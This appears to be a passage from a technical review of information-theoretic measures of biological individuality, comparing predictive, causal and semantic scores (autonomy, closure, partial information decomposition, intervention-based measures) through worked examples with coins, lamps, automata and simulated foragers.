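Krakauer and colleagues present the scores as three distinct forms of individuality. A summary from the Santa Fe Institute, where several of them work, describes three kinds of individual but also a gradient from whirlpools through coral reefs and spiderwebs to organisms. The scores do not produce that gradient in any obvious way. The natural scale would be A\*'s share of the total when the system gets credit first. On that scale, a system that keeps its own state is at the top and one that copies its environment is at the bottom. The push-button lamp ought to represent the colonies in the middle, but its A\* is zero, so it is also at the bottom.

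The history of the formulas gives another reason for doubt, because A and A\* began as two measures of a single property. In a 2006 working paper, published in revised form as *Autonomy* (2008), Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues looked for a measure of how far a system determines its own behaviour. They proposed a version of A conditioned on the environment's history as well as its present state, and wrote that it works well when the system cannot influence its environment. When the system has full control of its environment, they recommended A\* instead. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, which applies the measures to programs that learn by trial and error, assigns them to the same two cases.

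The two coins from the start, one that someone turns over with probability one in ten and another that copies it a second later, show why one formula was not enough:

| System | Environment | A\* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying coin | Coin it copies | 0.53 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Coin it copies | Copying coin | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0 |

When the copying coin is the system, A gives the right answer, because all of the coin's apparent persistence comes from its neighbour. When the leading coin is the system, A gives the wrong answer, because the environment is a delayed copy of the system and A subtracts 0.32 bits that the environment got from it. A\* is right for the leading coin but wrong for the copying coin. The right formula therefore depends on which side controls the other, and neither score shows which side that is. The choice of formula was a matter of method in the 2006 paper, but by 2020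 it had become a distinction between organisms and colonies. In the 2020 example, the system never influences its environment, so by the earlier advice A would be the right measure throughout, and the weathervane's 0.70 would be misattributed to it.

The group also changed how it interprets nC. In 2014 Krakauer and colleagues took a high value to mean that the analyst had found "the wrong unit of analysis", a collection of poorly integrated parts that can be explained only by appeal to everything outside it. In 2020 they took a high value to indicate a third kind of individual. Their 2014 proposal for colonies used A\* − A, which they expected to be high where system and environment combine in complex ways. But it is −1 for the exclusive-or rule, their own standard example of such a combination. Assigning colonies to A, as they did in 2020, fixes this sign problem.

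Bourrat (2024), in *Adding causality to the information-theoretic perspective on individuality*, argues most directly against distinguishing three kinds of individuality. He has no objection to using different concepts of individuality for different purposes, as an immunologist and an evolutionary biologist may need to. But Krakauer and colleagues derive all three scores from one idea, that an individual carries information about itself into the future and keeps its integrity. One can therefore ask which score best measures individuality in that sense, and Krakauer and colleagues give no reason to prefer any of them.

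Bourrat rules out nC first. Individuality, on this definition, concerns the relation between a system and its own future, whereas nC concerns the relation between the environment and the system's future. A low nC doesn't help identify individuals either, because the system that keeps its own state and the system that shows a fresh coin toss both have nC = 0. Bourrat still finds nC useful for measuring sensitivity to the environment. If two systems are equally good individuals, a difference in nC might indicate which would change more readily under new conditions.

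This argument is sound under the definition, but it does not settle whether a tornado is an individual. Bourrat holds that something its environment passively rebuilds at every moment is only a "reconstructed entity". He expects Krakauer and colleagues to agree, but they probably would not, since they deliberately include vortices. They could reply that a tornado is an individual to a lesser degree, but the evidence for that would be its low A\* or A, and nC would still measure what the tornado depends on.

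Of the remaining two, Bourrat prefers A, because A\* can be high when the environment is responsible for both the present and the next state of the system. He regards even A as a stand-in for a causal measure, which requires interventions. His preference makes sense for the weathervane and the copying coin, but it is less convincing for organisms that shape their surroundings, such as a beaver that builds a dam. The water level then carries information that the beaver put there, and A subtracts this information from the beaver's score, as it does for the leading coin.

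Researchers have tended to use the scores as measurements. Rajpal and colleagues computed all three for the same groups of simulated species, with A\* as the main score and the others as checks, and did not sort the groups into organisms and colonies. *Community First Theory* does sort living cells into classes, using the difference A\* − A and the information a cell shares with its neighbours. However, most of those cells change class between one division and the next, so the classes are phases in a cell's life rather than kinds of cell.

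The scores seem better understood as three measurements than as three kinds of individual. Every system has all three scores at once, and the same system can shift from a high nC to a high A\* when its environment changes. Three kinds could still turn out to exist if mammals, ant colonies and vortices formed separate clusters when plotted by their scores. This is an empirical question that requires data from all three, and the 2020 paper tests its categories only on a pair of two-state units.

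## Measuring closure, and separating shared from joint influence

A system is informationally closed when its environmental determination, nC, is zero, which means that knowing its surroundings doesn't improve a prediction made from its own present state. The idea comes from *Information and closure in systems theory* (2006) by Bertschinger, Olbrich, Ay and Jost, three of whom later worked on the theory of individuality.

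### Trivial and non-trivial closure

Closure is trivial when the environment carries no information about the system's next state, as with a lamp that keeps its state whatever happens around it. Closure is non-trivial when the environment does carry such information but the system's present state already contains it.

Suppose someone looks at a street lamp every noon and every midnight. The lamp is always off at noon and on at midnight, so the observer can predict its next state from its present one. The sky predicts it equally well, because a bright sky now means a lit lamp next time. The sky therefore carries 1 bit about the lamp's next state, which is I(S′;E). But an observer who has already looked at the lamp learns nothing more from the sky, so nC is 0.

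The 2006 paper introduced a quantity to pick out such cases, non-trivial informational closure or NTIC:

NTIC = I(S′;E) − nC.

It is 1 bit for the street lamp and 0 for the lamp that ignores its surroundings. It also equals, by the chain rule, A\* − A, the difference that *Community First Theory* later used to classify living cells.

The street lamp's scores are the same whether it has a timer or a light sensor, although the sensor makes it completely dependent on the sky. Krakauer and colleagues accept this consequence. They write that closure requires only that the system's state predict whatever influence the environment has, not that the system be causally independent.

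The 2006 paper was written with cognition in mind. Biehl and Kanai (2020), in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, quote its assumption that a cognitive system reduces the flow of information from its environment by modelling that environment. If so, a high NTIC might be a sign of modelling, and researchers would not need to find a map or other representation inside the system.

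In the pair of coins where one copies the other, the leading coin is non-trivially closed (its nC is 0 and its NTIC is 0.32 bits) even though it contains no model of the copy. NTIC would be just as high if the overlap between the two coins had arisen through learning.

### A model that never becomes closed

Biehl and Kanai also tried NTIC on a system that certainly builds a model. The system counts the heads and tails from repeated tosses of a coin with fixed odds. A statistician who starts from a standard prior and learns the odds by Bayes's rule would update in the same way, adding one to the count of whichever side came up. The tally is therefore a complete model of the coin, even if nobody interprets it that way.

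They compared the tally with the whole sequence of past tosses, not just the latest. NTIC then equals the entropy of the tally minus the entropy of a single toss. For a fair coin, that is 0 after one toss, 0.5 bits after two, 3.4 after a hundred and 6.7 after ten thousand, and it grows without limit. nC stays at 1 bit, because every toss changes the tally and no record of earlier tosses helps predict the next one. The best possible model of a fair coin therefore has an ever higher NTIC but never becomes closed. A coin that always lands heads is the easiest to model, yet its NTIC is always zero.

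The single-step formula compares the tally only with the latest toss, and it gives an NTIC of −0.99 bits for a fair coin after a hundred tosses. The latest toss alone provides almost no information about the new tally, but it provides a full bit when the old tally is known. The same system can therefore have an NTIC at either extreme, depending on how much of the past the analyst includes.

These results also conflict with Krakauer and colleagues' interpretation. They rename NTIC "environmental coding" and interpret it as comparing what a system encodes about its environment innately, for example by inheritance, with what it has to encode through ongoing interaction. When NTIC is large, they write, "nature dominates nurture". But Biehl and Kanai found that the starting counts have no effect on any version of NTIC that they computed. A tally that begins with a thousand tosses built in has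 the same NTIC as one that begins at zero, and this NTIC, which grows over time, comes entirely from experience. Built-in knowledge that is the same in every history has no entropy, like the unvarying boulder, so it could affect NTIC only in an ensemble of systems that start with different counts.

### How much history to subtract

The amount of history matters for colonial individuality too. An event outside the system may have set its present state some time ago, and the environment's present state may no longer show any trace of it. *Autonomy*, the 2008 paper from which the colonial score descends, therefore conditions on the environment's history. With m environmental states, from the present one backwards, the measure is

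A<sub>m</sub> = I(S′;S | E, E₋₁, …, E₋₍ₘ₋₁₎),

where E₋₁ is the environment's state one step ago. With m = 1 this is the colonial score A.

In a simple example, an operator controls a lamp remotely. Each second the operator sends "on" with probability 1/4, "off" with probability 1/4, and otherwise nothing, which leaves the lamp as it is. When there is no signal, which is half the time, only the lamp's present state predicts its next one, so A is 0.5 bits. An observer who also knows the previous signal can infer the lamp's present state half the time without looking at it, so A₂ is 0.25 bits. The score halves with every further step of history. In the limit the lamp has no autonomy, because past signals fully determine its state.

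A\* doesn't depend on the history and is 0.19 bits for this lamp. The version of NTIC with history, A\* − A<sub>m</sub>, therefore changes sign, from −0.31 bits with one step of history to 0.06 bits with three.

Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, objects that with a long enough history A<sub>m</sub> may capture only the random noise in a system's own parts. She argues that memory frees a system from its immediate surroundings, so one should not discount it altogether. Bertschinger's 2009 summary of *Autonomy* for the Max Planck Society likewise reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory. The remote-controlled lamp supports her objection. It keeps displaying the last instruction while the operator is silent, and an account of individuals should be able to register this kind of persistence. The short history registers it, while the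 long one traces where the persisting information originally came from.

*Autonomy* adds that A<sub>m</sub> works well only if the environment does not interact synergistically with the system. If only the combination of the two determines what happens next, one cannot attribute the result to either alone.

### Four parts instead of two

The usual tool for isolating such combinations is partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010. Liardi, Down and colleagues illustrate the aim with two letters in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026). Information is synergistic when one letter contains a coded message and the other contains the key, because neither reveals the message alone. It is shared when both letters contain the same plain message. Shannon's theory has no separate measures for these two effects, which partly cancel when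 both occur.

For a system and its environment, the decomposition splits everything that the two reveal about the system's next state into four parts:

I(S,E;S′) = shared + unique to S + unique to E + synergistic.

Krakauer and colleagues describe shared information as adaptive, unique information as the memory of one side or the other, and synergistic information as regulatory. Each score combines two of these parts.

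| Quantity | Parts |
|---|---|
| A\* | shared + unique to S |
| A | unique to S + synergistic |
| I(S′;E) | shared + unique to E |
| nC | unique to E + synergistic |
| NTIC | shared − synergistic |

The table shows why A\* and A can disagree in either direction. Both include what is unique to the system, so which measure is larger depends only on whether the shared or the synergistic part is larger. The table also shows a weakness of nC, which adds together the environment's own contribution and an effect that the system helps to produce.

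Ordinary information theory gives only three independent equations for these four parts. An analyst can measure A\*, I(S′;E) and the total, but needs one more rule to determine the four parts. Calculating NTIC doesn't require this rule, because subtracting A from A\* cancels the part unique to S.

A closed system doesn't need a rule either, provided no part can be negative. If nC is zero, the part unique to E and the synergistic part are also zero. The shared part then equals NTIC, and the part unique to S equals A. For the street lamp, the whole bit is shared. For every other system, the answer can depend on the rule.

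### Two rules and a panel of two lamps

The system is a panel with two lamps, and its environment is a coin. The steady lamp never changes and is on in half of all panels. The signal lamp shows, at each step, how the coin has just landed. The panel's next state records two independent bits, one already in the panel and one from the coin, so A\* and I(S′;E) are both 1 bit and the total is 2 bits.

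The minimum-mutual-information rule sets the shared part equal to the smaller of A\* and I(S′;E), which here is 1 bit. That leaves nothing for either unique part, so the remaining bit must be synergistic.

Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, propose a rule based on betting. The system has unique information about its next state if, for some bet on that state, a gambler who sees only the system can do better than one who sees only the environment. A gambler guessing the steady lamp does better by seeing the panel, and one guessing the signal lamp does better by seeing the coin, so both the panel and the coin have unique information.

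To turn this into a number, Bertschinger and colleagues note that each gambler uses only one pairing, either S with S′ or E with S′. They consider every joint distribution of the three variables that keeps the distributions of both pairs fixed, and define the part unique to S as the smallest value of I(S′;S|E) among them. The panel has only one such distribution, because both bits can be read from the next state. The parts unique to S and to E are 1 bit each, and the shared and synergistic parts are zero.

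The table gives the results, in bits, for the panel and four simpler systems. In the fourth row, the lamp will be on next only if it and an outside switch are both on now. Every system except the street lamp starts out independent of its environment, with each lamp, switch and button equally likely to be in either state.

| System | nC | NTIC | Shared and synergistic, minimum rule | Shared and synergistic, unique-information rule |
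|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp that keeps its own state | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Street lamp | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Push-button lamp (exclusive-or) | 1 | −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Lamp that needs a switch | 0.5 | −0.19 | 0.31 and 0.5 | 0.31 and 0.5 |
| Panel of two lamps | 1 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

The rules agree everywhere except on the panel, where they lead to opposite interpretations of the same numbers. Under the minimum rule, in the terms used by Krakauer and colleagues, the panel has 1 bit of adaptive information, 1 bit of regulatory information and no memory. This is hard to accept, because the panel's steady lamp simply keeps its previous state. The minimum rule goes wrong because it compares only amounts of information, and although each side provides 1 bit, those bits are about different lamps.

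NTIC does not depend on the rule and is zero under both. But it is also zero for the lamp that keeps its own state, which has no contact with its surroundings, so NTIC alone cannot distinguish isolation from a panel that is half under outside control. Analysts who report NTIC should also report nC.

### Why the dispute continues

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 competing decompositions and find no consensus on which is best. Part of the disagreement concerns the two-bit case. The panel has four possible states: A (both lamps off), B (only the signal lamp on), C (only the steady lamp on) and D (both on). Someone who sees that the steady lamp is off can rule out C and D. Someone who sees the coin land on the side for "off" can rule out B and D. Both observers can rule out D, and Finn and Lizier count this common exclusion as shared information even though the sources are independent.

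This argument has some merit, but it does not seem relevant to the study of individuals. The analyst wants to know whether the system holds information that its environment also holds, and the steady lamp carries no information about the coin. The unique-information rule gives the expected zero here, whatever labels one uses.

However, this measure can give a positive shared part even when a system and its environment are independent. For the lamp that needs a switch, the shared part is 0.31 bits, because seeing either the lamp or the switch off tells an observer the same thing, that the lamp will be off next. So a positive shared part doesn't establish that a system has adapted to its environment or learned anything about it. For the panel, which records both of the bits that determine the lamp's next state, the shared part is zero, but it rises to 0.31 bits if the two bits are replaced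 with a single bit for whether both are on. Coarse-graining the description of a system could therefore create apparent adaptation.

The minimum rule avoids this defect, since its shared part never shrinks when the next state is described in more detail. Liardi and colleagues checked all 19 measures against 20 such properties and found that none satisfies them all. The unique-information rule satisfies the most, at 16. Critics say this rule can overstate the shared part by inflating the correlation between the sources, and that it rests on too narrow a kind of bet.

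The chain rule for mutual information also applies to the variables being predicted, so one can add them one at a time. Liardi and colleagues prove that shared information cannot obey such a rule if it meets Williams and Beer's basic requirements: it must not depend on the order of the sources, must equal mutual information when there is only one source, and must never grow when a source is added. An analyst who enlarges a candidate individual one variable at a time can therefore update A\*, A and nC term by term, but has to recompute the shared part in full at each step.

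More problems arise if the analyst splits the environment, say into food and temperature, which makes three sources. Suppose there are three switches, any two of which determine the third, and the next state records all three. The record contains only 2 bits, but each switch shares its 1 bit with the other two taken together, which makes three separate shared parts of 1 bit each. These add up to 3 bits, so some other part must be negative. The unique-information rule handles only two sources. For individuality scores, it is safest to treat the environment as a single source and report the four parts under at least two rules, with a warning wherever the rules disagree.

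### The measures on evolved automata

Albantakis compared many candidate measures of autonomy on simulated agents whose wiring is completely known. Each agent had up to four hidden units between its sensors and motors, and both the connections and the function of each unit evolved. The agents had to follow a path on which symbols marked left and right turns. In the easiest task, each symbol always had the same meaning. In the other two tasks, one with two symbols and one with four, the meanings changed at random from trial to trial, so a good agent had to find out which symbol meant left and remember it.

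She ran evolution 50 times for each task and took one agent from each final generation. All 50 agents completed every path in the easiest task, compared with 31 of 50 in the task with two changing symbols and 16 of 50 in the task with four. These 97 agents were about equally successful, but their networks differed. Some had loops between hidden units, while others passed signals only forwards, except for units that fed back into themselves. If a measure varies among these agents within the same task, it must therefore reflect how they work, and if it does not vary, it probably reflects the task.

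Albantakis calculated A<sub>m</sub> with four steps of history, using the agent's sensors in place of the whole environment. It was close to zero in the easiest task and about 1 bit in the other two, and varied very little within each task. The bit probably represents the remembered meaning of the symbols. Because the agent got this information from its sensors, she suspects that A<sub>m</sub> would shrink towards zero with a longer history, as it does for the remote-controlled lamp.

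A\* differed between all three tasks and was highest in agents with loops between units. But these networks contain no randomness, and A\* correlated at 0.99 with the entropy of the agent's activity, so it was in effect measuring how varied an agent's behaviour was. nC and NTIC differed little between tasks, and neither clearly correlated with integrated information, a causal measure of how far the parts of a system constrain one another as a whole.

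When Albantakis set the states of the networks by intervention instead of observing them, the resulting version of A<sub>m</sub> varied substantially among agents with the same task. Its correlation with the observational version was 0.70. This suggests that the observational score is much more informative about what a task requires than about how a network meets that requirement. The agents are tiny, and sensors are only a part of an environment, so the exact figures may not carry over to organisms. However, hidden wiring cannot explain the contrast between the two versions, because these networks had none.

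Albantakis also points out that measures of closure may give similar results for one unified system and for several independent modules. For example, two unconnected lamps in different cities, each of which keeps its own state, are jointly closed with an nC of zero. An analyst can therefore use a high nC to detect a boundary that leaves out something relevant, but cannot use a low nC to detect one that includes too much.

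## Telling causation from correlation

None of the scores so far can distinguish a system whose earlier states help cause its later ones from one whose earlier states only predict them, and this is Bourrat's main objection. He takes "propagating" information to mean this kind of causation, whereas mutual information measures only association. Krakauer and colleagues might not accept that reading, since their notion of closure does not require causal independence. But some of them had worked on causal versions of these measures by 2008, and Bourrat finds it surprising that the 2020 paper does not use those versions.

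### A system that only follows its surroundings

His counterexample is an environment that fully determines both its own next state and the system's. The copying coin fits this description except that its environment changes slightly at random. The coin copies a neighbour that changes only one second in ten, so its A\* is 0.53 bits even though A is 0 and nC is 0.47.

Now suppose someone turns the copying coin over by hand. A second later it shows what the neighbour was showing when the coin was turned, as it would have done anyway, so the turn has no later effect. The neighbour is a confounder, a common cause of the coin's present state and its next one. A\* becomes more misleading the more slowly the neighbour flips. If the neighbour flips once in a thousand seconds, A\* rises to 0.99 bits, although the copying coin still has no effect on its own future.

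### Setting a state instead of observing it

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value without changing anything else that affects the outcome. Real experiments only approximate this. In a randomised trial, for example, chance decides who gets a drug, so a patient's age or income cannot influence both the treatment and the recovery. Bourrat applies the idea to individuals by defining causal individuality as

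Â = I(S′;Ŝ),

where the hat on S means that someone sets the system's state instead of observing it. Â is the information that the next state carries about the state that the experimenter chose. For the copying coin it is zero.

It is sometimes possible to calculate Â without touching the system. The trick is to change the weights in an average over the environment's states:

- observed: p(s′|s) = Σ p(s′|s,e) p(e|s)
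- after an intervention: p(s′|ŝ) = Σ p(s′|s,e) p(e)

The first line weights each environmental state by how often it occurs when the system is in state s. The second weights it by how often it occurs overall, because s is independent of the environment when an experimenter chooses it.

In a hundred seconds, the copying coin and its neighbour match about ninety times and differ about ten times. When the copy shows heads, the neighbour usually does too, so the copy's observed chance of showing heads next is 0.9. The mismatches show that the copy's next face depends on the neighbour rather than on its own current face, because in each of them the copy's next face follows the neighbour. Weighting each face of the neighbour by one half gives a 0.5 chance of heads next, whichever way someone sets the copy.

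*Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008) takes the conditions for this adjustment from Judea Pearl's work on causation. The variables adjusted for must not be effects of the state that one imagines setting, and they must block every path that leads back from that state to a common cause and forward again to the outcome. In the basic model of system and environment, the environment's present state meets both conditions. It cannot respond to the system until the next step, and anything in the past that affects the system's next state does so through the present states of the system and environment.

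The data must also contain every relevant combination of states. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) gives an example in which some are missing. A fair bit is copied into both X and Y, so they always agree. A third unit, Z, may simply copy X, or it may copy X when X and Y agree and toss a coin when they don't. Both mechanisms produce identical records, so no amount of passive data can distinguish them. If an experimenter fixes Y and sets X at random, however, Z carries 1 bit about X under the first mechanism and 0.31 bits under the second.

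They make the same point with the two swapping lamps, which copy each other and start in opposite states. The left lamp alternates between on and off, as would a lamp that had no connection to its neighbour and reversed its own state every second. In both cases, A\* is 1 bit and nC is 0. Switching the left lamp by hand distinguishes the two cases. If the lamps are swapping, the change appears in the right lamp a second later and Â for the left lamp is 0. If each lamp is blinking by itself, the change stays in the left lamp and Â is 1 bit.

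### Conditioning on too much

Adjusting for everything outside a system can hide the system's influence on itself. Consider a man with severe memory loss who writes down each evening what he is thinking about and reads the note in the morning. For anyone who has seen the note, knowing his evening thoughts doesn't improve a prediction of his morning thoughts. Yet if a visitor had changed the subject before he wrote the note, he would have written a different note and had different thoughts in the morning. His evening thoughts influence his morning thoughts through the note, which is outside him, so conditioning on it blocks that path.

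Bourrat constructs a case of this type by splitting the environment into two parts and letting some influences act within a single time step. One part, E<sub>a</sub>, affects the system immediately and persists, as the weather might affect the man's mood today and tomorrow. The system immediately affects the other part, E<sub>b</sub>, which then affects the system at the next step, as the note does. The analyst should condition on E<sub>a</sub>, because it is a confounder, but not on E<sub>b</sub>, because it carries a real effect of the system on its own future. The appropriate quantity is then I(S′;S|E<sub>a</sub>), and A is too low because it conditions on both parts.

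This is correct for the two time steps in his diagram, but a longer-running process needs one more adjustment. In his model, E<sub>b</sub> also affects its own next state, so yesterday's note influences both what the man thinks today and what today's note says. This makes yesterday's note a confounder of today's thoughts and tomorrow's, so the analyst should condition on it but not on today's note. The analyst can determine this only from a causal diagram based on knowledge of how the system works.

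### Is causal individuality the same as A?

The push-button lamp is a case where Â and A differ even in the basic model, where nothing acts within a time step and one needs to adjust only for the environment's present state. Bourrat concludes that the two are equal in this model, though not in general. That conclusion looks natural because A, which is I(S′;S|E), conditions on the environment.

Someone presses that lamp's button every other second on average. If an experimenter sets the lamp to on, it stays on unless someone presses the button, so the chance that it will be on next is one half. The chance is the same if the experimenter sets it to off. The next state therefore carries no information about the experimenter's choice, and Â is 0, whereas A is 1 bit.

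The discrepancy comes from the order of two operations. The adjustment formula averages the probabilities over the environment before one calculates the information, whereas A is calculated by finding the information for each state of the environment and then averaging. In the button example, the lamp's present state has a strong effect in each state of the environment, but the two effects are opposite and cancel if one averages the probabilities first. Similarly, a drug that saves half of its patients and kills the other half can leave the death rate unchanged.

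Ay and Polani's measure, information flow, has a version for each order. In one, the experimenter holds no other variable fixed, and the flow from S to S′ equals Â if the experimenter sets each state of the system as often as it naturally occurs. In the other, the experimenter also sets the environment, measures the information between Ŝ and S′ with the environment held at each of its states in turn, and averages over those states.

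This second version is also not quite the same as A. A weights the system's states by how often they occur with each state of the environment, whereas the experimenter sets the system's state independently of the environment. The table gives all four quantities in bits for systems from earlier in the report. The last row is the pair of coupled units with α = 1, β = 1 and an environment with memory. In every row, each state of the system occurs half the time, and the experimenter also sets each state half the time.

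| System | A\* | A | Â | Flow with environment set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin that copies its neighbour | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The neighbour, with the copy as its environment | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Push-button lamp | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coupled unit in a steady environment | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

In the first two rows, both causal measures get both coins right, while A\* is right only for the leading coin and A only for the copying coin. In the last row, most of the unit's apparent persistence disappears once the contribution of its steady environment is excluded. The two causal values in that row would not change in a random environment, because they do not depend on how closely the unit happens to track its surroundings.

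The push-button lamp requires a choice between measures. In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) argue that the strength of a direct influence should never be less than the conditional mutual information it generates. By that standard, the lamp's influence on its own next state is at least 1 bit, and Â is wrong. They also reject A as a general measure, because it is zero whenever the environment is an exact copy of the system, however strong the system's effect. Ay and Polani's information flow does not satisfy them either. They propose treating each causal arrow as a channel, corrupting it, and measuring how much the joint distribution of all the variables changes.

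The order of averaging matters for individuality because it changes what is measured. Â measures how well someone could steer the system's future by setting its state without knowing anything about its surroundings. The flow with the environment set measures how much the system's state matters in its actual surroundings. The second seems closer to what Krakauer and colleagues want to measure in colonies, which hold together by constantly interacting with their surroundings. A large gap between the two indicates that the effect of the system's state depends on the environment, and Bourrat examines Â under different imposed environments when testing for new levels of individuality.

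Holding other variables fixed can also create a flow where there was none. Ay and Polani compare their measure to putting dye in a river, but warn that information doesn't behave like water. Suppose a master switch always sets two other switches to the same position, and a lamp lights only when those two differ. The lamp stays dark whatever anyone does with the master switch. If someone holds one of the two switches in place, the master switch controls the lamp completely, and the flow rises from 0 to 1 bit.

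### Which states to impose

An experimenter who sets a system's state has to decide how often to choose each possible state. *Measuring Causal Specificity* (2022), which applies the same mathematics to genes and their products, shows that the measure is not well defined until someone supplies a probability for each state of the cause. Bourrat mentions three options: giving every state equal weight, copying the proportions found in the population, or staying within a normal range.

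The choice of weights can change Â greatly. For a genetic switch that keeps its position faithfully but is on in only one cell in a hundred, Â is 1 bit with equal weights and 0.08 bits with the natural proportions. Janzing and colleagues describe this as the difference between potential and factual influence. They prefer the natural proportions, partly because the effects of rare states are hard to estimate from sparse data. Restricting the states to a normal range is useful when some states are destructive. If an experimenter gave equal weight to every body temperature between 0 and 100 °C, a mammal's Â would mostly measure the difference between being alive and dead.

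The score also depends on how often the environment is in each state. If someone presses the lamp's button one second in ten instead of every other second, the lamp behaves like the coin that someone occasionally turns over. Â rises from 0 to 0.53 bits, while A stays at 1 bit, even though the wiring hasn't changed. Intervening removes the effect of confounders, but the score still doesn't depend on the mechanism alone, so a comparison between two systems is only fair if the experimenter treats both in the same way.

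### What a causal measure can miss

Lizier and Prokopenko compared the predictive and causal measures on a cellular automaton, a row of on-or-off cells that all update together. Each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Under the rule they used, rule 54, most of the row settles into a repeating background. Small patterns called gliders travel across this background and collide.

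Transfer entropy, which is nC with a longer history, was 0.080 bits from each cell to the one on its right, given the receiving cell's last sixteen states. It was 0.193 bits when the state of the receiving cell's other neighbor was also given. Information flow from each cell to the one on its right was much higher, at 0.523 bits.

The background explains much of the gap. Each cell there repeats a cycle of up to four steps, so its own past predicts its next state almost perfectly and its neighbours add nothing to the prediction. But a cell with only two states could not sustain a four-step cycle alone. It depends on its neighbours, and changing the state of one would change what the cell does next. The street lamp with a light sensor is a simpler example.

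Transfer entropy, the predictive measure, is high along the gliders' paths, where a neighbour's state gives information about a glider's arrival that the cell's own past does not. Information flow is no higher in a glider than in the background, because the same rule operates everywhere. Anyone looking for individuals in this automaton would surely want to find the gliders, and they don't stand out on a map of information flow. Lizier and Prokopenko recommend using information flow to establish which cells influence which, and transfer entropy to follow the resulting patterns.

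### Information that a system needs in order to last

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's thought experiment of moving rocks and birds to new surroundings is also an intervention, but on the relation between a system and its environment. They call the information that a system turns out to need for its survival semantic information, because it matters to the system itself. A weathervane has a good deal of information about the wind, but none of it is semantic, because scrambling it would not make the weathervane fall apart any sooner.

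Their method requires a measure of how well the system is surviving, which they call viability. They use the negative of the entropy of the system's state after a chosen time, because living arrangements of matter are extremely rare. The possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by an estimated factor of 2<sup>46,000,000</sup>, so if the entropy is high, the system is almost certainly not alive. However, low entropy does not guarantee that the system survives or keeps its identity, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function.

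The calculation then has four steps:

1. Take the actual joint probabilities of system and environment at the start, and calculate the system's viability at the end.
2. Pair systems with environments at random, which destroys all the mutual information between them, and calculate the viability again. The loss is the value of the information.
3. Repeat this with partial scrambling, in which the system can no longer distinguish certain states of the environment but can still distinguish others.
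4. Find the scrambling that removes the most information without changing the viability. Whatever information remains is semantic.

In their worked example, food lies in one of five places in a row, and an agent in the middle knows exactly where. That knowledge amounts to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The agent can eat anything within one place of where it stands, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in one of the three middle places, which takes 1.37 bits. The other 0.95 bits are meaningless to it. If the experimenter scrambles all of this information, the agent often starves, and after five steps its viability is 22.1 bits lower. Each of the 2.32 bits is therefore worth about 9.5 bits of viability on average. Since physics sets the same minimum energy for acquiring a bit as for reducing entropy by a bit, the knowledge is worth about 9.5 times the minimum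 energy needed to acquire it.

The information scrambled in this example is what the agent already has at the start, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert call stored information. They also define an observed version for information that a system acquires over time, such as a bacterium's readings of where food is more concentrated. In that version, the experimenter scrambles the transfer entropy from environment to system at every step and leaves the starting state unchanged.

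The value can be negative. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better if its senses were scrambled. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) uses such cases to look for better delivery settings, since the actual arrangement can be improved when a scrambled system fares better.

Semantic information partly answers the complaint that persistence alone cannot distinguish organisms from hurricanes. If hurricanes are moved at random among warm seas with cool air above them, they are in much the same condition an hour later, so the value of their information is low. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a large amount of semantic information is necessary for life, though perhaps not sufficient. But the result for hurricanes depends on which locations are included. If dry land were included, random moves would put many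 hurricanes there and weaken them, and their position over warm water would count as information that they need.

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the idea to a simulated forager that moves at constant speed, burns fuel, and dies when the fuel runs out. The forager turns towards food that comes within 4 units and collects any food within 1 unit. Its viability is its expected lifetime. The team added noise to the forager's sense of direction, so that it set off at a random angle to the food, up to a maximum error. They simulated 10,000 foragers at each of 200 noise levels.

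Lifetimes hardly changed until the maximum error reached about 14.5 degrees, and then fell steeply. Geometry explains the threshold. A forager that aims at food 4 units away, with a reach of 1 unit, cannot miss if its error is smaller than that. If the noise spreads the forager's headings over a fraction η of the full circle, each sighting provides log₂(1/η) bits, and the threshold is

log₂ π − log₂ arcsin(r/R),

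where r is the forager's reach, R is the range of its sensor and the angle is in radians. For a reach of 1 and a range of 4, this is about 3.6 bits. The threshold stayed in the same place when Sowinski and colleagues changed the forager's speed, and when they replaced its straight-line search with three other strategies, including a random walk.

The forager also shows a problem with the original definition, which counts information as meaningless only if scrambling it leaves viability exactly the same. Even a small error makes the forager travel slightly further to its food and shortens its life a little. Taken literally, the definition makes every bit from the sensor semantic, and a perfect sensor of direction supplies infinitely many. The figure of 3.6 bits depends on ignoring losses too small to matter, so anyone applying the measure to real organisms must decide how large a loss to ignore.

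## Estimating the scores from limited data

The examples so far calculated scores from known probabilities. A researcher who has only a record of measurements must first estimate the probabilities, usually by counting how often each combination of states occurs and treating the observed proportions as the true probabilities. This method tends to make unrelated variables look informative about each other.

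Suppose two people each toss a fair coin twice, at the same moments. A quarter of the time, both coins change face between the tosses. Each coin's face then perfectly predicts the other's, and the mutual information estimated from the counts is 1 bit. In all other cases the estimate is 0. The average estimate is therefore 0.25 bits, although the coins are independent, because there are no negative estimates to cancel the positive ones.

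More data shrink the error. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives its approximate size. If the variables have |X| and |Y| possible states and there are N independent samples, the average excess is

(|X| − 1)(|Y| − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

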